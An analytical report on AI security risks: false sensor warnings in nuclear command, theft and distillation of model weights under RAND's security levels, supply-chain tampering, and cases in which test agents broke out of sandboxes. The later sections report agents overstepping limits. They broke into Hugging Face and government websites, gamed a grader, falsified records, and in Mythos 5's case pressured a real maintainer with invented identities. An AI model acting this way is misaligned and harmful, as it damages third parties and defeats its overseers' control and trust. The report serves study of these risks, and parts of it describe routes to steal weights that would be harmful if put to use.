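False information is a more plausible route to a nuclear launch than a stolen code, because the people with authority to launch would carry out the remaining steps themselves. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite registered reflected sunlight as American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Neither case involved AI or an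 attacker, but in both a person doubted the warning.

AI could be used in this process to classify heat signals from satellites, combine reports from many sensors, search intelligence for signs that an adversary is preparing to attack, or list the president's options. Governments publish little about which of these uses they have adopted. Combining sensor reports probably deserves the most caution. The officers in 1979 could compare sources that had not all gone wrong together. If one model merges those sources into a single assessment, an enemy needs to deceive only that model, unless officers can still see the original readings and have time to check them. They may not have time, because missiles can arrive within half an hour.

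On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary contained a similar point. Sullivan also said neither country had seemed about to hand its weapons over to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

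The statement is worth having, but it covers only the decision. A president who decides alone, based on a false warning from an AI system, has still kept human control in the sense that the two leaders affirmed. American policy under Biden went further. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that his administration wanted a human "in the loop" both for informing nuclear decisions and for executing them. Even that would not help much if the human only passed on what a model had produced. Each government would also find it hard to check whether the other was keeping its word.

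### What is public, and what would settle it

Much of the evidence on real weapons is secret. GAO named no weapon in its 2018 report and kept the details for a classified briefing to Congress. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, does publish a yearly summary, most recently the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But according to POGO, a watchdog group, the Pentagon removed the links to these reports from its website, citing operational security, although POGO could still find the files there. A government that had fooled an enemy's AI would probably keep quiet about it, and so would the victim. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks fail.

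The Pentagon may not know how vulnerable its own systems are. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* concedes that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems and that the methods are still emerging. In January 2025, the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against AI and cyberattack (Bertuca, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut nearly 100 civilian posts at the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), and some of the remaining staff now oversee weapons outside their expertise. The Government Accountability Office warned in June 2026 that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems,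 watchdog warns*, 2026).

SABER, a DARPA programme, comes closest to the right test. DARPA wants a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air systems in realistic battlefield conditions. These systems could enter service within one to three years. The programme lasts 24 months and proposals were due in May 2025, so it is unlikely to finish before the middle of 2027.

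A convincing trial would give the red team only information that a foreign intelligence service could plausibly obtain. The team would drive the same vehicle past the same drone with the vehicle bearing a calculated pattern, covered by an ordinary camouflage net, or left uncovered. If the pattern worked no better than the net, armies could treat adversarial examples mostly as a new form of camouflage. The team would need many attempts, since even 30 independent failures in a row could occur with a true success rate of almost 10 per cent.

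To test for serious backdoors, one group could secretly poison the training data of several language models to instil a behaviour useful to an attacker, such as leaving a certain site out of summaries. The developers would give these models and some clean ones all their normal safety training. A second group that did not know the trigger would try to tell the poisoned models from the clean ones. If the backdoors survived and the second group did no better than chance, the 250-document result would be much more alarming than it is now.

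The use of AI in nuclear warning needs to be tested with people. In an exercise, an AI system that combines data from several sensors could give officers a false warning of an attack. Half the officers would see only the system's warning, and the other half would also see each sensor's readings. The exercise would show how many officers in each group caught the error before the deadline for a decision.

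## Theft of AI models and tampering with their supply chain

A spy who deceives a model or hijacks an agent depends on a system that someone else runs and can repair. He would be better off with his own copy of the model. If he couldn't get one, he could alter the model, or the software around it, before his target installs it. If either is easy, a developer's safeguards protect the public much less than they seem to, because the most dangerous users won't use the developer's service.

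### What a thief gets

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, but they are only files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the most widely used study of how to protect them. It explains that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, or an engineer could memorise it and take it out of the building.

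The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. He also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some are separate programs that check requests and answers, and he doesn't run them. Others come from safety training, which he can weaken or remove by training the model further on his own examples.

A model's safeguards can depend heavily on separate filtering programs. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters, while Mythos 5 is restricted to invited users because it is skilled at breaking into computers. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too.

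Nobody would be monitoring how a thief used a stolen model. Anthropic could block the GTG-1002 spies' accounts, but a thief running his own copy wouldn't need an account. He could also use the weights to calculate inputs that fool the original model, which could endanger the developer's customers even if he never used the copy for anything else.

But stealing the weights doesn't give the thief computers, staff or the next version. A few break-ins need far less computing power than serving millions of people or training a successor. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, the 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents read during one intrusion would cost at most $7,000, which a state can easily afford. The stolen model will also become outdated, so the thief has to improve it or steal again.

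According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the best models of their time have leaked permanently, a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weakly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

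### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The rival needs its own computers and engineers, and the copy may be poor at anything the rival didn't ask about.

In September 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese AI companies of copying its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that they included Moonshot and DeepSeek. The accusation comes from a competitor, but Anthropic is also the company best placed to see the questions sent to its models.

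Theft and distillation also require different defences. Locking the weights in an isolated room does nothing to prevent distillation, because the copier uses the same service as a paying customer. The developer can limit how many questions each account may ask, as RAND recommends, but a determined copier can open more accounts. The copier learns little from a question the model refuses to answer, so filters that block dangerous requests give some protection against distillation, though none against theft.

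### RAND's five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill and defines a security level for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Second proof of identity, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
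| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

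RAND identified 38 ways attackers might reach a model's weights. Many are familiar, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, exploiting an unpatched flaw, or finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Others involve bribery, blackmail, getting an accomplice hired, bugging a room, tampering with equipment before delivery, or a military takeover of the building. An organisation can't make up for weakness against one route by spending more on another, since a thief needs only one that works.

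The classes of attacker differ most on the harder routes. An amateur may have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state has more than an 80 per cent chance, according to RAND's (2024) summary of the study. Both figures are for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and are informed guesses based on interviews with 32 experts.

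The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The classes may also be going out of date. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) said AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. If so, defences that could stop ordinary criminals in 2024 may not stop them now. RAND had warned that its estimates could change substantially over time.

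### The December 2026 report

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what they needed against a state like China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to" do so.

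RAND designed level 3 to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, so a company just below it may be vulnerable to them as well as to China, which the news coverage focused on. Mehta writes that the existing safeguards may be effective against cybercriminals. That could be true of most gangs even if the companies are still exposed to the most skilled ones.

Anthropic told the newspaper that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

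According to Mehta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Rud.is, citing the same report, writes that the monitoring Anthropic carries out after the fact did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

The weakness against insiders comes partly from policy. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its safety policy so that the security standard for its more dangerous models no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's more demanding third version requires protection against insiders, recommends that the whole industry guard against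 everyone up to the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

An independent estimate is slightly more favourable to the industry. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. He stressed that no developer states its level publicly. These are all judgements, but neither Rosen, the unnamed sources, the speaker nor Anthropic itself thinks a leading developer could reliably keep out a determined state.

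A better test would have a skilled team try to steal a dummy file, as large as the real weights, from the systems that hold them. The developer could publish whether the team got the whole file out and how long it took anyone to notice. RAND already includes attempts like this among its SL4 measures. Customers and officials would learn more from a published result than from a rating by an unnamed source, though the developer would have to withhold the team's method until it had fixed the flaw.

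### Insiders and the OpenAI recording case

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk, and one case of AI espionage by an employee has been proven in an American court. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding took thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He took documents rather than a model, but a rival can use them to learn how to build one.

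The OpenAI case of October 2026 is so far only an allegation. According to the criminal complaint, employees found an audio recorder on 30 September, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say it had been there for about two days. They accuse a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 of hiding it.

CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* describes the evidence in the complaint. The engineer allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. On 5 October, after the company had removed the recorder, he allegedly went into the room and looked behind the television. Security staff searched a bag he had left unattended that day and reportedly found a similar device.

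The Justice Department charged an OpenAI employee with trying to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint doesn't give a motive, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* notes that he is presumed innocent.

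A recorder could not capture a terabyte of weights from a conversation, but it might capture the architecture, the research plans, or the names of people with access to the weights, any of which could help a later theft. Even if the allegation is true, the case is better evidence that insiders can get close to secrets than that they can steal a model. It also shows a defence working, although the conference room had no camera when somebody planted the device.

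### Slowing a theft down

Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave. Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. A thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, the thief needs 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Security staff then have much longer to notice the theft, and half the file is of little use if they stop it midway.

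Such a limit is possible because the legitimate output is small and the weights seldom need to be sent out. A token of English text is roughly 4 bytes, so 100 kilobytes a second can carry about 25,000 tokens a second, enough to serve 500 users at once at 50 tokens a second each.

A popular service has far more than 500 users, so it needs many such channels, and a thief may be able to use several of them. The thief can also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. The compressed model is somewhat worse but often still useful.

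| What the thief manages, at 100 kilobytes a second per channel | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One channel, full file | 116 days |
| One channel, file compressed to a quarter | 29 days |
| Ten channels, full file | 12 days |
| Ten channels, file compressed to a quarter | 3 days |

The developer therefore has to limit the total data leaving all the machines that hold the weights, not just the rate on each one. It should also build the limit into hardware, as RAND advises for SL4, because an intruder with administrator rights can change a software setting.

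Some thefts bypass the limit. A dishonest employee might carry out a disk, or copy the weights from a research machine that nobody put behind the limit. This is one reason RAND wants developers to keep every copy on a small number of monitored systems. The limit also doesn't stop distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers. And 116 days may not be long for a patient state. RAND found that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, so the delay helps only if the developer is actively looking for them.

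The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless for legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. Both sides could be right about different systems. A text service sends out little data per user, but researchers who study a model's internal workings may need to move a great deal.

### Altering a model before it arrives

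Most organisations that use AI did not train the model themselves. They download it or connect to it over the internet, run it with code libraries written by strangers, and link it to other companies' services. An attacker who tampers with any of these can reach many organisations at once.

A model file can be dangerous even if its weights are sound. One common format can hold code as well as numbers, and a computer may run that code as it loads the file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models on Hugging Face with malicious code hidden this way. The site's scanner had not flagged them, partly because the files were compressed in an unusual format. The researchers thought the files were more likely a test of the method than a real campaign. Developers can avoid this trick by using a format that holds only numbers.

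Tampering with a code library can do damage much faster, because programmers' computers often install new versions automatically. In August 2025 attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The added code collected passwords and keys from programmers' machines. The attackers also tried to use any AI coding assistants installed on those machines to help search for valuable files.

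Connected services can expose an organisation without any change to its software, as the ConnectWise customers found. AI developers also depend on suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The contractors had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

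According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it led to a version of Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took weights or altered anything. But the contractors got some of what a thief would want, the use of a powerful model without its full safeguards, and Anthropic apparently didn't notice until somebody told it.

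A customer can check a digital signature, a code that reveals whether anyone has changed a file since its publisher signed it. This catches tampering in transit, but a publisher can unknowingly sign a model that already has a backdoor from its training data. The customer can also wait a few days before installing a new version of a library, so that others can find any malicious code first. But waiting also gives fast attackers, such as those who use ARTEX, more time to exploit known flaws, so urgent security fixes probably need a quicker route than ordinary updates.

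RAND's security levels are a poor guide to the danger of tampering because the study deals with theft. Some of its measures still help, such as regularly comparing a system with a clean copy and requiring suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. Limits on outgoing data hardly help, because a saboteur doesn't have to move the whole model out, as a thief does, and may need to change only a small part of it.

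### Whether better security is worth slower research

Rosen says the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. Mehta notes that this could slow the development of new models. Researchers would have to wait for permission to use the weights, and fewer of them would get it. RAND found that its experts disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to bring the number of people who can access the weights down to the low tens.

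In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that strong security is worth its cost. Secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, he says, while models improve in months, so a government that waits for a serious theft will be too late. He wants Washington to treat the leading developers as strategic national assets. His opponents say that companies already have strong reasons to protect their work, and that innovation and export controls will keep America ahead. Export controls do strengthen their case, because a thief without enough advanced chips can do less with stolen weights.

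In an invented example, a developer is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft would wipe out the lead. Strong security would prevent the theft but delay the developer by two months. If *p* is the chance of a theft, the expected lead is 12 × (1 − *p*) months without the security and 10 months with it. The security is worth having if *p* is above about 17 per cent. If the security only halves the chance of theft, *p* has to be above about 29 per cent.

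If a state badly wants the model and the developer is at or below SL3, a chance of 29 per cent doesn't seem far-fetched. But a theft might not wipe out the whole lead, because the rival would still lack the staff and the next version, and that would raise the threshold. The example also leaves out any harm the thief does with the model, and counting that harm would lower the threshold. People who fear loss of control would object to counting the two months as a drawback, because they want development to go more slowly.

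Developers' own incentives to protect their models are probably too weak. A developer loses sales if a rival steals its model, but if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the loss. This is a good argument for Neuberger's view that governments should require more. But a badly written rule could make developers buy the measures on a list rather than the ones they need, and RAND warns against using its levels as a compliance regime for a similar reason.

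The case for security should be especially persuasive to officials who want to "stay ahead" of China, because if America builds better models that China can steal, part of the money spent on the race benefits China. Clayton told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are both "realities", according to Asianet Newsable.

### Whether open models make theft matter less

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. RAND accepts that guarding particular copies is pointless once a developer has done this. Many ARTEX attackers already use Chinese models, which they didn't need to steal. If open models are nearly as good as closed ones, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one, and an agency might do better to spend its money on patching websites.

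Distillation strengthens this argument. If a company distils a closed model and publishes the result, everyone gains access to some of the closed model's abilities without any theft. Guarding the weights perfectly would only have delayed that access.

But the argument is about models that are already public, and spies will want unreleased ones. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 off general release because it judged the model's offensive skill to be a meaningful advance, and a thief who wants that advance now can't get it from openly released models. Secrecy also gives the thief an advantage over defenders, who can study a published model and use it to find their own flaws but won't know what to expect from one stolen in secret.

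The value of stealing a closed model therefore depends largely on how long open models take to match it at a dangerous task. Evaluators could measure this by giving each new open model the cyber tests that restricted models passed earlier. Holding up a thief for 116 days would deprive him of nearly all his advantage if the gap is usually three months, but he would keep most of it if the gap is two years.

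## Break-ins by AI agents that no hostile actor ordered

People who wanted to get in were behind the ARTEX break-ins. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. If agents will do this without an enemy directing them, an agency that follows Obama's directive is watching for only some of the intruders. How much that matters depends on whether careless testing caused these break-ins or whether better testing wouldn't prevent them.

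### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to see what its models could do without them. An unreleased research model, which the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

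Many of the exercises were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent, across many attempts. These made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved exercise was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

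OpenAI had two months of warning. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task tried and failed to get out to the internet to fetch files it needed. Other agents soon began leaving notes for each other in the shared service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

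The agents escaped again within days through a different flaw. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 found a message board that one of them had set up and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day the agents broke in, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

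The agents were fairly well organised. One agent, while active, gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others recruited agents that had little working time left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise but help the other agents.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator access across several parts of the company's systems in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

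The agents' actions and written reasoning suggest that they were trying to pass the test. METR found that within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise. But they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the agents could have handed in the answers they already had.

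OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR says they joined the attack because it would help the group's research into cheating, which seems more likely, since so many of them had no need of a solution. Whatever their motive, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, according to METR. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined quickly. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small trials. When the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they were trying to fool the automated grader, and METR saw no case aimed at people.

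OpenAI discovered its agents' role partly by luck. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems set off an alert. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. It withdrew the test, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model.

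METR acknowledges that its investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the main model, and they had to use often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They also admit they considered that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important without acknowledgement, but nobody outside the company has checked what the research model would do in other circumstances.

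### The other cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found break-ins at three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). After finding a fourth incident in August, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI's search was expected to take months, and by late September the company had notified dozens of third parties, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI agents accessed US government sites*. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* covers the Australian case, and Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* covers the American ones.

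| Date | Developer | System reached | Harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Third parties' systems | Unauthorised access, no worse than in the three cases below by Anthropic's first assessment | Anthropic found it in August |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | A company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target | Credentials and several hundred rows of data taken, some records deleted | Anthropic's review in July |
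| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | A security company, through a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 systems, and the agent used stolen credentials to enter a database | The same review |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | An unrelated company's web application | Unauthorised access, until the agent stopped | The same review |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | A statistics portal of Australia's Medicare programme | Agent got round access limits, with no sign that it reached patient records | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September |
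| Disclosed in September 2026 | OpenAI | A US Census Bureau website | Agent used exposed credentials to get data that wasn't sensitive | OpenAI's review |
| Disclosed in September 2026 | Probably OpenAI | The US Education Department's civil rights website | None found, because the attempt failed | The research company Transluce found it |
| May 2026, and August of 2025 or 2026 | Anthropic | The State Department's visa application form | 20 false applications, none processed | Anthropic told the department in October |

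Kumari writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Meta had a similar incident with its Muse Spark model.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. Some were break-outs, but the count also includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so not all 44 were break-ins.

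Most of the harm in the table came from agents that had been told to attack something, but the agents involved with the visa forms and the government websites were not on hacking exercises. OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed involved "mundane research tasks", and the agent that tried to get out on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet. So agents doing ordinary work also overstep their limits, although they have done far less damage. Sam Altman said in September that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe OpenAI had seen.

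### Britain's 122 test runs

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of models' hacking skill and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the tests (about 8 per cent). That rate sounds alarming because companies are connecting this technology to their email.

The institute's test setup made such actions much more likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left the internet connected, which it no longer does as standard, and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. The task was also to break into a simulated network. An AI office assistant has its safeguards on, is not asked to break into networks, and often has no internet connection, so the 8 per cent figure does not predict what one will do.

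The figure is also unrepresentative of AI models in general. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If those 43 runs are among the 122, the other 79 produced one such case.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve its exercise and turned to a real project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. Kumari reports that when the institute investigated further and told the model that its targets were real people unconnected to the test, the model often acknowledged the harm and carried on.

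Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. Because the replays started after the run had already gone wrong, the 83 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would begin such an attack unaided. But all four models faced much the same situation, so the large gap between Mythos 5 and the others must come mostly from the models rather than the set-up.

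### Product failure or early loss of control

In July Anthropic described its own cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the model (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly stated in September that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". On this reading, a bad test is like a faulty brake, and the company that built it should pay for the harm it caused, as Clayton says. If that is right, we would expect break-ins to happen where the set-up is faulty, agents to stick to the assigned task and stop once they learn that a target is real, and the break-ins to end when engineers repair the set-up.

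The competing explanation is that people have begun to lose control of their agents. If this is right, agents will keep going after they learn the truth and will get around fixes, the same thing will happen at several developers, and operators will find out late.

Much of the evidence fits the first reading. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when given the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Neither company found an agent with aims of its own beyond the exercise. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

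The missing safeguards fit both readings, since they explain why nothing stopped the agents but not why the agents attacked.

In September, Anthropic moved away from the first reading. It had originally accepted that its models took the internet for a simulation, because they said so in their written reasoning. When it reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that its own earlier claim about the model's beliefs had been too strong. An internal model praised in July for stopping on its own carried on in most reruns. Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it recognised as real, but did so much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the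 attack.

The model's persistence is harder to classify. OpenAI wanted a persistent model and trained one, so in a sense it worked as intended. But OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased over the run, because agents that cheated successfully earned the reward. A company can fairly be held liable for that, but it is still a defect in the model, and a better sandbox would contain it without fixing it.

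The first reading explains the agents' coordination least well. An open connection doesn't cause isolated agents to set up a message board and divide the work. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from training in which agents worked together through an official tool. That is plausible, and it would make the coordination another side effect of training that nobody foresaw. However, each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, so the evidence on large-scale coordination comes from one case.

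Late detection is weaker evidence of a loss of control than it seems. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving on 27 June and let the test continue. That was a bad decision, but they could have stopped the test. The repairs of 5 and 6 July are more troubling, because OpenAI knew about the problem by then and tried to fix it, yet agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI shut them down within days once it decided to, but it could not undo the break-in. "Early loss of control" is therefore too strong if it means that OpenAI could not stop its agents. "Configuration error" is too weak because, even if OpenAI is responsible for leaving the opening, the term doesn't explain why the agents used it as they did.

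Tests with the usual safeguards on, solvable tasks and clearly stated limits would help show which of the two readings is right. If unsanctioned actions nearly disappeared, developers could treat the problem as a matter of product quality. Anthropic's first results are mixed. In a simulated copy of the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30 per cent of the time, which is a large improvement but still a very high rate. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better with real targets. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they happened.

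### What the victim can see

Hugging Face could tell that its intruder was an AI agent, but not whose. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but the model behind them remained unknown, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company reported the attack to law enforcement. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but before then he had little evidence from which to judge intent.

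The evidence that would clear the operator is all in the developer's records, which show the task the operator set, the agent's reasoning, and the absence of any order to attack. The victim sees only the damage, which a foreign intelligence service could also have done. What the intruder took may be a clue to who was responsible. The agents at Hugging Face downloaded private test material, which would be an odd target for a spy, though a competing AI company might want it.

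Many victims won't have even that much, because they never notice the break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected its models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, recalls that former American officials had warned in August that government systems could face unintended intrusions by agents. When Transluce found suspicious agent activity on websites linked to the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control, it couldn't establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

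Attribution therefore now requires finding out whether anybody ordered an attack, as well as whose computers it came from. Hugging Face's investigation turned up OpenAI's name in the address of the internal service that the agents had used. But an address can't show whether anybody at the company gave an order, and between governments an order distinguishes a hostile act from an accident.

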